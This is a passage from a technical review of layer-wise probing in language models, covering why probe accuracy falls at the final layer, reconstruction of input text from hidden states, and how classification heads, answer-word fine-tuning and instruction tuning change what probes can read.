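In the extreme case, where all versions of a question succeed or fail together, a test set of 67 questions would have a standard error of nearly 6 points at 65% accuracy. Picking the best of 24 independent layers could then produce a false drop of about 11 points. GPT-Neo-1.3B's drop was more than three times as large, and results varied much less between splits than this extreme case implies.

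Qwen2.5-32B is harder to judge. Its accuracy on the document task dropped 4.9 points from the peak to the last layer, and both accuracies have 95% intervals of about 3 points either way. Because they come from the same splits, the difference may be more certain than the separate intervals suggest. The last layer is probably a little worse than the best layer for locating an answer, but the true gap could be well below 4.9 points.

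## Why probe accuracy falls at the last layer

Probes that separate true from false statements do best on the middle layers of Llama 3 8B. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes this result but does not settle why accuracy falls in later layers: the information "either gets lost or can no longer be separated linearly". At least two other explanations are possible. The probe may train poorly because the final states are badly scaled or because a few large directions unrelated to the label dominate them. The probed texts may also differ from the pretraining data in a way that makes the late layers less useful for them.

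| Explanation for the drop | With a strong nonlinear probe | With rescaled states | With texts like the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model discards the information | Drop remains | Drop remains | Drop remains |
| The model recodes it nonlinearly | Drop shrinks | Drop remains | Drop remains |
| Scale or dominant directions hamper the probe | No clear prediction | Drop shrinks | Drop remains |
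| The probed data are unfamiliar | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Drop shrinks |

More than one of these can be true. Discarding, recoding and bad scaling are changes to the state, while unfamiliar data and next-token training are possible causes of those changes.

### Four short reviews

A layer can keep all the information about a label in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Suppose a model reads one of four short reviews, and the label y is +1 if the adjective is "good" and −1 if it is "bad". Let z be −1 if the review contains "not" and +1 if it doesn't. A middle layer holds the pair (y, z). The last layer holds (yz, z), where the product yz is +1 if the review is favourable overall.

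| Text | Middle layer (y, z) | Last layer (yz, z) |
|---|---|---|
| The film was good | (+1, +1) | (+1, +1) |
| The film was not good | (+1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| The film was bad | (−1, +1) | (−1, +1) |
| The film was not bad | (−1, −1) | (+1, −1) |

The probe has to predict y, the adjective. At the middle layer it can read y directly and get all four cases right. At the last layer, y is still exactly recoverable, because multiplying the two coordinates gives yz · z = y. But a linear probe can't multiply coordinates. It can only compute a score and predict "good" when the score is positive:

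score = a · (yz) + b · z + c

The two "good" texts score a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. The two "bad" texts score −a + b + c and a − b + c, which also add up to 2c. To classify all four correctly, the probe would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative, which is impossible because the sums are equal. It can classify three correctly. For example, with a = b = 1 and c = −1, it is wrong only about "The film was not good".

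A probe trained in the usual way would do even worse. If the four texts are equally common, the training loss is lowest when a, b and c are all zero, so the probe gives each label a probability of 0.5 for every text. Accuracy would fall from 100% to chance even though no information had been lost. Standardising the states wouldn't help, because both coordinates already have a mean of zero and the same spread. The same change would let a linear probe classify overall sentiment, yz, correctly for all four texts, up from at most three at the middle layer.

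Hidden states in real models have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, so a model could write yz in a new direction and leave y where it was. The residual connection keeps y in its original coordinate unless an update cancels it, which in the example means adding yz − y. The example therefore shows that recoding can lower probe accuracy, but not how often this happens in real models.

### Why accuracy can rise with depth

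Each layer computes its states from those of the layer before and has no other access to the text. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, says that such a step cannot add information:

I(label; states at layer l+1) ≤ I(label; states at layer l) ≤ I(label; text)

Here *I* is mutual information, and "states" means the states of all tokens together. Pimentel and colleagues used this inequality to argue that BERT's states hold no more information about a label than the sentence itself, and exactly as much if every state is unique. So if probe accuracy rises from one layer to the next, the label must have become easier for the probe to extract.

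A single token's state is a partial exception, because attention can bring it information from other tokens. BERT's CLS token, for example, starts with no information about the text. In a decoder, this exception matters little for the last token after the first layer, because its state is by then almost surely different for every text.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a kind of information that can grow through processing. They first fix a set of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Then they compare the lowest loss these predictors can reach with and without the state:

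usable information = lowest expected loss without the state − lowest expected loss with the state

The loss is the same logarithmic loss that pretraining uses. If every possible predictor is allowed, usable information equals mutual information. If only some predictors are allowed, processing the data can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which determines the original text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Decryption makes the message usable without adding information in the ordinary sense.

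In the four reviews, both layers hold one bit of information about the adjective, but the amount a linear probe can use falls from one bit to zero at the last layer.

### Do final states still determine the text?

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, in almost all decoders, two different texts never have the same final state at the last token. If two texts with different labels did share that state, the model would have lost the label. The proof uses the distance between the states of two prompts, which is a very smooth function of the model's weights. This distance is therefore either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has no chance of hitting. For any two prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that gives them different states, which rules out the first case. They then show that gradient descent almost surely never moves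 the weights into that set.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends this argument from the final layer to the layers below. It holds in an idealised setting where numbers have unlimited precision. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, no two prompts shared a state at full precision or with 8-bit rounding of the states. With 4-bit rounding a few did, mostly in deeper layers.

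The distances between states also grow with depth. Nikolaou and colleagues found that, among 100,000 prompts, the two closest last-token states in Llama 3.1 8B were 0.001 apart at layer 1, 0.129 apart halfway through and 0.620 apart at the last layer. This is only weak evidence that late layers preserve texts better, because von Strauss found that the growth comes mainly from the vectors getting longer, while separation relative to their length stays roughly constant.

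Researchers can even reconstruct texts from these states. Nikolaou and colleagues work from left to right, trying tokens at each position until the model reproduces the stored state. They recovered all 100 of their 20-token test prompts exactly from GPT-2. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* uses a different search method and reports recovering 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. However, both methods need the model's weights and the states at every position, so each state only has to identify one token given the earlier ones. Recovering a whole text from the last token's state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

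When a probe fails, the information is, strictly speaking, still in the model's state. But if the difference between positive and negative reviews shrinks to a tiny and irregular part of that state, no probe trained on a realistic number of examples will find it, so for practical purposes the information is lost.

### What nonlinear probes recover

Recoding doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. If it did, a good nonlinear probe should do about as well at the last layer as in the middle, and the available comparisons don't show this. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) probed models for directions and angles in descriptions of someone turning around. Nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones overall, but in Qwen2.5-VL-7B the accuracy of both kinds rose up to layer 20 and declined over layers 21 to 28.

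*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) made a similar comparison in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. On the study's measure of spatial information, switching to a probe with two hidden layers raised the last-layer score only from 0.066 to 0.086, while the same kind of probe scored 0.214 at layer 2. CLIP isn't trained to predict the next token, so this result is better evidence about recoding in general than about decoders.

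A nonlinear probe has more weights to fit and can fail where a simpler one succeeds, so neither study proves that the information is gone. In the CLIP study, the nonlinear probe did worse than a linear probe on vectors that recorded only which words a caption contained.

Linear probes miss some information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. But this could explain the drop in accuracy only if linear probes miss more at the last layer than at the middle layers.

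*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried to read a model's answer from its states in 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens worked in 61 of them, and a simplified tuned lens worked in one more. A nonlinear probe recovered the answer in another five, and none of these methods worked in the remaining five. The simplified lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate, so a full linear probe might have worked in some of the five cases that seemed to need a nonlinear probe.

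The same study shows how a nonlinear probe can mislead. On a task about the colours of objects, the probe ranked the right answer in its top ten 82% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. On a control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang, the figure was 88% to 99%. Without the control, the probe's scores would have suggested that the colours were readable in all six models.

### Scale and dominant directions

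In their experiments on word meaning, Liu and colleagues found that standardising the states raised the accuracy of the best layer in every comparison.

| Model and token read | Raw states (%) | Standardised states (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, the word | 60.9 | 63.6 |
| Llama 2, the word in the second copy | 64.5 | 68.1 |
| Llama 2, the end of the prompt | 71.1 | 72.7 |
| BERT-large, the word | 67.8 | 71.0 |

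BERT-large gained about as much from standardising as Llama 2 did, so the problem isn't specific to decoders. The gains may overstate the benefit for probing, because Liu and colleagues compared states by cosine similarity instead of training a probe. Even after standardising, the best layer for the word itself was only layer 11 of 32.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They trained linear probes for 24 text-classification tasks on token-averaged states from nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Probing the output of a layer at 60% depth instead of the last layer's output raised accuracy by only about 0.5 points on average. Probing the normalised state just before the feed-forward block at that depth raised it by 2.4 points.

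Most of the gain therefore came from changing what the probe read within the layer. One likely reason is that normalisation brings all token states to a similar size before averaging, so a few very large states can't dominate the average. The comparison changes more than scale, though, because the normalised state is taken before the feed-forward update and the layer's output after it. Odonnat and colleagues also chose this readout after seeing the results on the same tasks, which makes its advantage look slightly larger than it is. Depth still mattered after normalisation, since in all nine models some middle layer's normalised states beat those of the last layer.

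In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the token marking the beginning of the text has extremely large states in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. They proved that such extreme values concentrate a text's states in a few directions, and they suggest that this helps explain why middle layers are best for comparing texts. But the concentration occurs in the middle layers, where probes tend to do well, so concentration alone can't explain why the last layer does worse.

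### Token diversity and probe accuracy

Hoang and colleagues measured how widely the token states of a text spread, using the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …))

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the singular values of the matrix of token states, each divided by their sum. A singular value measures how much of the matrix lies along one direction. The effective rank is 10 if ten directions are equally strong, and close to 1 if one direction dominates.

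Effective rank was a poor guide to probe accuracy across models. On average over seven datasets, GPT-Neo-1.3B kept 96.5% of its peak effective rank at the last layer, but its probe accuracy dropped steeply on both retrieval tasks. Falcon-H1-1.5B kept only 15.2% and lost almost no accuracy on key-value lookup.

Mamba2 and Mamba2Attn allow a closer comparison because both have 2.7 billion parameters and the same training data. Mamba2Attn has attention in six of its 64 layers, and Mamba2 has none. On key-value lookup, Mamba2 kept 10.0% of its peak effective rank and Mamba2Attn kept 11.7%, but last-layer probes scored 55.1% on Mamba2 and 90.8% on Mamba2Attn. On the document task, Mamba2Attn kept less of its effective rank than Mamba2 but was again easier to probe.

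Effective rank and probe accuracy are more closely related within a single model. On key-value lookup, layers with a higher effective rank tended to have higher probe accuracy in all six transformers, with rank correlations from 0.31 to 0.85, and in half of the hybrid models. On the document task, the same was true of five of the six transformers. Both measures change with depth, so a correlation across layers doesn't show that one causes the other.

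Probe accuracy doesn't have to track token diversity, because a linear probe needs at most ten directions to choose among 11 positions, however widely the states spread in other directions. The effective rank also describes the tokens within one text, whereas these probes compared the last token's state across texts. In these results, token diversity predicts accuracy poorly across models, but poor scaling could still hamper a probe.

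### The case for next-token training

Skean and colleagues use entropy as evidence for their explanation based on next-token training. Their entropy measure resembles the logarithm of the effective rank but uses squared singular values. It is low when a few directions account for most of a text's token states. In Pythia 410M, entropy dips sharply in the middle layers. It stays high throughout BERT, and it varies less across layers in Mamba than in Pythia. The dip grows during training and is deeper in larger Pythia models.

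The results for image models are consistent with this explanation. In AIM, which predicts the next image patch, entropy dips at the intermediate layers where probe accuracy peaks. The other four models, whose accuracy rises to the last layer, showed no comparable dip. Skean and colleagues conclude that predicting a sequence of words or image patches one step at a time leads a model to filter out detail in its middle layers. They leave the cause of this compression to future work.

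Probe accuracy drops at BERT's last layer even though BERT has no dip, so the dip can't be necessary for the drop. We may also learn little from the dip about what most tokens hold, because squaring the singular values exaggerates the largest one. If one singular value is 10 and nine others are 1, the largest makes up 53% of the sum but 92% of the sum of squares. One token with an extreme state can therefore produce a deep dip, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the dip appears together with the extreme state at the beginning of the text.

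### The case for distribution shift

Skean and colleagues tested their image models on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was also in the models' pretraining data. In *Layer by layer, module by module* (ICLR 2026), Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues argue that this overlap hid the weakness of the last layer. They took a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet, and probed it on 11 other image datasets.

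Late-layer probes stayed accurate on flower photographs but were less accurate than middle-layer probes on images with added noise. When Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each dataset before probing, the last layers became the best ones to probe. They conclude that a shift between the pretraining data and the probed data is the primary cause of the decline in deep layers.

This result, like the drops in BERT, is evidence against next-token training being the only cause, because the model had learned to classify whole images. The evidence for distribution shift is weaker. Odonnat and colleagues couldn't measure the shift directly, so they ranked the datasets by the fine-tuned model's accuracy, which also depends on how hard each dataset is. Fine-tuning also made the images familiar and turned the probed label into the training target, and the last layer could have improved for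 either reason.

In their larger study of 15 vision models and 18 datasets, Odonnat and colleagues compared probing at the best location for each dataset with probing the last layer's output. Choosing the best location improved accuracy more on datasets where the last-layer probe made more errors, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a probe that is already 99% accurate has almost no room to improve. They describe the findings as "observational, not causal".

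The larger study also weakens the case that next-token training explains the fall. Choosing the best place to probe reduced errors by 10.8% in AIMv2, a successor to AIM that is also trained to predict sequences. It reduced errors more in two model families without such training, by 15.7% in ViT and 12.1% in DINOv2. However, these figures combine the effects of choosing a layer and choosing what to read within it.

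Odonnat and colleagues didn't relate the gains to distribution shift in their language models. In an earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?*, Skean and colleagues examined whether exposure to training data might cause an unusual two-peaked pattern of entropy in middle layers, but that analysis doesn't address the drop in probe accuracy.

The results of Hoang and colleagues' retrieval tasks are weak evidence against distribution shift as the main cause in decoders. Key-value lookup uses random identifiers that the models are very unlikely to have seen, while the document task uses ordinary questions and prose. If unfamiliar text caused the drop in accuracy, the drop should be larger on key-value lookup, but it was smaller in all six transformers. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

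### Experiments that would separate the explanations

To test for recoding, researchers could train linear and nonlinear probes of several sizes on every layer, with a control task for each. If the model has only recoded the label, the drop in accuracy at the last layer should shrink as the probes become more powerful, whereas it should remain if the label is lost for practical purposes. The amount of training data also matters, because a large probe may fail on 2,000 examples and succeed on 200,000. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a measure by Voita and Titov that accounts for this by combining a probe's performance with the effort needed to reach it, such as the number of examples.

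The effect of scale is easier to test. Standardising each coordinate over the training set doesn't change how accurate the best linear probe can be, because the probe can undo it by adjusting its weights, so any improvement must come from better training of the probe. A fair test would standardise every layer the same way and tune the penalty on large weights separately for each. If the drop disappears, it came from how the probes were trained.

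Testing whether distribution shift causes the drop in probe accuracy at the last layer requires a model whose pretraining data is public, such as Pythia. Researchers could collect texts with the same kinds of label from inside and outside that data, match them for difficulty, and compare the drops without fine-tuning the model. If unfamiliar data is the cause, the drop should be much smaller for texts from the pretraining data.

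The matched encoders and decoders of Weller and colleagues would be a good starting point for testing the role of the training objective. But if accuracy fell more in the decoders, the cause could be either the causal mask or the training target. To separate the two, researchers would need a third model that has a causal mask but is trained to predict something other than the next token.

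## What fine-tuning changes

If the training target shapes what a probe can read from the last layer, fine-tuning on a new target should change what the probe can read. Researchers can attach a classifier to the final state, train the model to produce a label as a word, or train it to follow many sorts of instructions. These methods apply the loss to different final states, so where a label should become easier to read depends on the method.

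### A classification head on the last token

To turn a decoder into a classifier, researchers usually replace the unembedding with a task head that reads the last token's final state. If h is that state after normalisation, the head computes softmax(Wh + b), with one row of W for each of the K labels. This is a linear probe, except that training now adjusts the model as well as the head. With the same logarithmic loss as in pretraining, the gradient on the final state is:

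gradient on h = Wᵀ(p − y)

Here p lists the predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct label and 0s elsewhere. Training changes the model's weights so that h moves against the gradient.

Suppose the head gives a positive review a probability of 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative". Then p − y is (−0.3, 0.3), and the gradient with respect to the state is 0.3 times the difference between the two rows of W, "negative" minus "positive". Training therefore pushes the state in the opposite direction, "positive" minus "negative". The push for other reviews can differ in size and sign, but it lies along the same line.

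With more labels, the entries of p − y still add up to zero, because p and y each add up to 1. The gradient is therefore a combination of differences between rows of W, and K rows have at most K − 1 independent differences. A state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, but at any moment the gradient from a two-label head lies along only one direction. The same formula holds in pretraining, but there W is the unembedding matrix, which has tens of thousands of rows, so the gradient can point in almost any direction.

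The trained label should therefore become easy to read from the last token's final state. The head is itself a linear probe of that state, so the best linear probe must do at least as well as the fine-tuned model on the same texts. The loss doesn't reward the model for either keeping other information, such as a review's topic, in that state or removing it.

The limit of K − 1 directions applies only to the last layer and to one moment in training. W changes during training, so the directions can drift. In lower layers, the gradient has passed back through the layers above and can point in many directions. The last-layer states of earlier tokens receive no gradient, but they still change because all tokens share the same weights.

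### Answer words and instructions

A researcher can instead keep the unembedding and train the model to continue a prompt such as "Review: … Sentiment:" with the word "positive" or "negative". The model predicts that word from the last token of the prompt, the answer position. If each answer is a single token, the softmax denominators cancel, and the log-odds of answer a against answer b are:

log(P(a) / P(b)) = (w_a − w_b) · Norm(h)

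Here w_a and w_b are the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix, and h is the final state at the answer position. If "positive" scores 6.0 and "negative" scores 4.5, the log-odds are 1.5, so the model assigns "positive" about 4.5 times the probability of "negative".

The difference w_a − w_b is already a linear probe. If a model scores the right word higher for 94% of texts, a linear probe on its normalised final states can also be right for 94% of them. But a wrong answer from the model doesn't show that a probe would fail, because a probe can use any direction, not just the fixed one that determines the model's answer.

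This guarantee covers only the answer position. When the loss applies only to the answer, the final states of the input tokens again receive no gradient, so the label may not be readable from them.

Instruction tuning trains on many tasks at once, and no single pair of words represents the label. The last layer still predicts the next token, but in a different kind of text. A label should become easier to read at the answer position when the prompt includes a question about it and the model has become better at answering such questions. There is little reason to expect the final states of the input tokens to change much.

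### What happened to BERT's layers

In an early study of the effects of a task head, *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks. In MNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, using a head that reads the final CLS state. In SQuAD, it finds the words in a passage that answer a question, and in dependency parsing, it predicts which words depend on which. The researchers then froze each model and trained new probes for eight linguistic properties.

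| Property (scores out of 100) | Before fine-tuning | Change after MNLI | Change after SQuAD | Change after parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Phrases | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 |
| Relations between entities | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

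Across all eight properties, 21 of the 24 scores fell, but none by more than 2.9 points, and scores vary by about 0.7 points between repeated fine-tuning runs. The only large gain was for phrases after training on parsing, a closely related task. Small drops almost everywhere are roughly what one would expect from a training objective that neither protects nor removes other information.

Unlike these scores, a second kind of probe separates the layers. It reconstructs a sentence's grammatical tree from its hidden states. This probe did slightly worse after fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD, mainly at the final layer, and better after fine-tuning on parsing, from about layer 5 upwards.

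Merchant and colleagues measured where fine-tuning had changed the hidden states by computing pairwise similarities among 5,000 tokens in the original model and again in the fine-tuned model, then correlating the two sets. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the correlation was still 0.84 at layer 11 of 12. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, the states stayed close to the originals through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. Fine-tuning on parsing changed them from layer 4 or 5 onward. MNLI accuracy hardly dropped as long as the last two layers were fine-tuned.

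The changes were also much larger on text similar to the training data than on Wikipedia sentences, so a probe trained on unrelated text could miss much of what fine-tuning did.

Fine-tuning can change a model's hidden states without removing information from them. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) separates change from loss by testing fine-tuned BERT with both probes trained before the fine-tuning and newly trained ones. Fine-tuning affected the top layers most, and performance dropped more with the old probes than with the new ones. Part of the apparent loss of information was therefore a change in how the states encoded it.

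According to *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021), early studies by Merchant, Mosbach, Hao and their colleagues agreed that fine-tuning changes higher layers more than lower ones and doesn't erase linguistic information. The paper's own experiments on five tasks suggest that even the higher layers change only slightly.

The MNLI head reached 83.3% accuracy from the final CLS state, so the trained label was clearly readable there, but this doesn't show that the last layer was the best place to read it. Odonnat and colleagues came closer to testing that with a vision transformer, whose last layers became the best ones to probe after fine-tuning. There is little direct evidence from before and after fine-tuning for decoders with a classification head, so the prediction rests mainly on the derivation and on these other models.

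### Training a decoder to answer with a label

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested the prediction about answer words more directly by training OLMo 2 7B to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Every run used the same 20,000 general conversations. Some added 1,994 judgements of news articles with correct labels, others added the same number with random labels, and others added none. The loss covered the assistant's replies and the answer words but not the texts being judged.

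Laubrock trained the model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two small trained matrices to each chosen weight matrix. The table reports d′, the gap between the two classes' average scores, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 is chance, 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a negative value means that the class that should have the higher average score has the lower one.

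| Texts judged | d′ with no added judgements | d′ with random labels | d′ with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Local newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Laubrock calculated d′ from the log-odds of the two answers, which are the log-odds in the formula above apart from some averaging over prompts and spellings. Fine-tuning with correct labels therefore made authorship of news articles almost perfectly readable from the final state at the answer position. Probe results at the input tokens changed little, as the derivation allows. They also had little room to improve, because even simple word counts separate the human and AI texts almost perfectly in the newspaper and textbook collections.

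Fine-tuning can make a label readable along the answer words' direction only for the kind of text used in training. The trained direction ranked the chat messages backwards because the features that distinguish AI news from human news don't distinguish AI chats from human ones in the same way.

Two other studies of fine-tuned decoders provide weaker evidence. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. It fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights and used LoRA for the other two models, with their original weights compressed to 4 bits. On Yelp reviews, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the generated answer as follows.

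| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.12 | 91.33 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 70.00 | 94.41 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.13 | 94.12 |

These gains are weak evidence of how well the hidden states represented sentiment before fine-tuning. Guessing between the two labels would score about 50%, so a score near zero means the pretrained model rarely produced a valid label.

The study's layer-wise probes compare models fine-tuned on clean data with models fine-tuned on corrupted data, not models before and after fine-tuning. They still hint at which layers the labels affect. In one condition, 40% of the sentiment labels were wrong but the reviews were unchanged, so the labels were the only deliberate difference from the clean run. The two models' states were very similar in the early layers and generally diverged in later ones.

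On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between clean runs with different random seeds never fell below 0.89, while the similarity between clean and corrupted runs ranged from 0.11 to 0.42. This fits the idea that the training labels mainly reshape the upper layers, but similarity doesn't measure how well a probe can read sentiment from the states. The effect of wrong labels also varied greatly across seeds, with Llama-2's accuracy ranging from 27.2% to 95.7%.

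The study used the logit lens instead of trained probes for question answering and translation, and later layers did better. This improvement may only reflect later layers being more closely aligned with the unembedding.

In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) probed LoRA-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had learned to predict two numerical properties of a material from its chemical formula: the band gap, which affects how well the material conducts electricity, and the dielectric constant, which describes its response to an electric field. The probes read the last token of the prompt at every layer.

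For band gaps, probes on intermediate layers matched or beat the models' written answers. The written answers had a root mean square error of 0.96 electronvolts for Llama-3-8B and 0.90 for Mistral-7B. Venugopal and colleagues conclude that the step from hidden states to text is a bottleneck. Another possible reason is that the probes were trained to minimise numerical error directly, while token training does not reward a wrong digit for being numerically close.

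Dielectric constants gave the opposite result. At every layer and with every type of probe, the probes had an error of about 6 to 7, roughly three times that of the written answers. Most of the gap came from materials with unusually high values. For values near the average, the Llama-2-7B probe was slightly more accurate than the model's written answers.

The readout may contribute to this failure. A number often takes several tokens, and at the last token of the prompt the model only has to predict the first of them. It can work out the remaining digits at later positions, which the probe never reads. The log-odds guarantee doesn't cover these multi-token answers. Venugopal and colleagues didn't probe the base models, so their results don't show what fine-tuning changed.

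### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

The evidence on instruction tuning is better because developers often publish both the base model and the instruction-tuned one. In their 2026 study of instructions, Waldis and colleagues repeated their layer-wise probes on such pairs, with the instruction placed before the text. At the input tokens, the two versions had very similar accuracy curves. Accuracy barely differed in the lower layers, was slightly higher in the upper layers of the instruction-tuned models, and peaked at the same layer in both versions.

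At the output tokens, the instruction-tuned models held much more task information. They also answered better, which could explain some of the gain.

The slight gain in the upper layers at the input tokens is the most direct evidence here about the last layer. Instruction tuning may therefore slightly reduce the drop in probe performance from the best layer to the last, but it doesn't make the last layer the best one.

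Similar accuracy curves don't prove that a base model and its instruction-tuned version represent a label in the same way. A stricter test is to train a probe on the base model and apply it to the instruction-tuned model without retraining. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this for a probe that detects harmful requests. The four base models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had an instruction-tuned version and a distilled version fine-tuned on reasoning texts written by a stronger model.

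The probes read an average over the last eight tokens of the request, with no chat formatting, at a layer Tsatsos chose separately for each test. Their AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models. The change on the successors ranged from −0.011 to +0.027, and from −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of requests.

After fine-tuning, the direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. In a simplified picture where each class is a round cloud of points, a rotation of 30 degrees would leave the old probe with cos 30°, or 87%, of the new model's class separation. Tsatsos found that the old probes kept 88% to 98% in the distilled models, more than the cosine predicts for their rotations of 30 to 35 degrees. A linear probe measures only the component of a state along its own weights, so changes at right angles to those weights don't affect its output.

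In all eight cases, new probes on the successors scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the original probes had on the base models, so harmfulness could still be read from these tokens. But almost all the selected layers were below the last one, so the result does not guarantee that reading the last layer would work.

Laubrock ran a similar test on German texts at both the input tokens and the answer position. The test covered six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Apertus families, and the final post-trained version of each. Post-training combined instruction tuning with later stages that reward preferred or correct answers.

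When a probe trained on one version of a model was applied to the other, its d′ at the input tokens fell by at most 0.15 at any depth, averaged across models. Many probes had already reached the highest measurable score, which could hide a loss, but even on the harder chat messages the largest loss for any model was 0.16. At the answer position, the loss grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. Post-training had reorganised the states in these late layers much more at the answer position than at the input tokens.

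New probes could still detect authorship at the answer position after post-training, but in four of the six model families they did worse than on the base model for at least one collection of texts, with losses of 0.38 to 0.90. Waldis and colleagues found a gain, but they read different tokens and tested different labels, so the two results need not conflict. The models' answers about authorship also got worse, with d′ falling by 0.34 on average, whereas the answers in Waldis and colleagues' study improved. Both results fit the idea that instruction tuning favours information at the answer position only where it helps produce the replies in the training data.

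### Better answers without better probes

Laubrock also examined a task on which post-training improved performance. The models judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and probes read the answer position two thirds of the way up the model. The highest measurable d′ was 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, final model | Answer, base | Answer after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
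| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

The probes correctly classified every statement as true or false before and after post-training, but the Apertus base model's answers ranked false statements above true ones. Fine-tuning on example dialogues corrected the ranking but could not improve the probe's accuracy at that layer, which was already perfect.

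Laubrock applied a probe trained only on statements without "not" to the negated statements. In both base models, it ranked them backwards, apparently because its scores depended on whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the negation. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly. The base models already contained the information, but their main direction for truth did not reflect the negation. This may explain what had gone wrong, although Laubrock did not check whether the base models' answers followed that direction statement by statement.

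To find where the improvement arose, Laubrock copied hidden states from the fine-tuned model into the base model. In OLMo 2, copying only the states of the statement's tokens transferred 82% of the improvement in d′ at layer 12 of 32, but none from layer 20 upwards. In Apertus, copying those states never transferred more than 23%, while copying the states of the tokens after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10.

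Fine-tuning can therefore change the input tokens' representations in ways that affect the answer. The gradient argument allows for such changes in the lower layers, and a researcher who compared only the last layer at the input tokens before and after fine-tuning could miss them.

The authorship task also shows that the important changes need not be near the top of the model. Laubrock put the first 8 layers of the fine-tuned Apertus under the remaining 24 layers of the base model. On the textbook summaries, the answers' d′ fell from 0.43 for the base model to −0.50 for this hybrid. The fine-tuned model itself scored −0.04, so the hybrid exaggerated the effect. Still, the result is evidence against the view from BERT research that the top few layers account for nearly everything fine-tuning does.

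### Decoders retrained as text encoders

A last-layer readout is best suited to a decoder retrained to produce text vectors, because the loss then applies to the pooled vector itself. LLM2Vec (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) does this retraining in three steps. It removes the causal mask. It then trains the model to predict each masked token from the state at the position before it, as a decoder normally would. Finally, it applies contrastive training, in which each matching pair is two encodings of the same text that differ because training randomly switches off parts of the network.

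The gradient in this last step resembles that of a classification head. Suppose q is a text's pooled vector, and the rows of a matrix D are the vectors of the candidate texts, one of which is the correct match. If the model compares them by dot product, the gradient is:

gradient on q = Dᵀ(p − y)

Here p holds each candidate's predicted probability of being the match, and y marks the correct one. With 64 candidates, the gradient can span up to 63 directions, and the next batch of texts brings new ones. Contrastive training therefore favors keeping much more information in the final vector than training with a two-label head does, including whatever helps distinguish one text from another.

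Pooling determines which final-layer states receive the fine-tuning gradient. If the pooled vector q is the last token's state, that state receives the whole gradient. If q is an average over n tokens, each token's final-layer state receives 1/n of it. A last-layer probe should therefore use the same pooling as fine-tuning did.

This fits the results of Springer and colleagues, in which contrastive fine-tuning nearly closed the gap between averaging and last-token pooling. But a suitable loss doesn't guarantee that the last layer is best for every label. Sentence encoders, for example, peak early under averaging.

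## Choosing a readout and comparing models fairly

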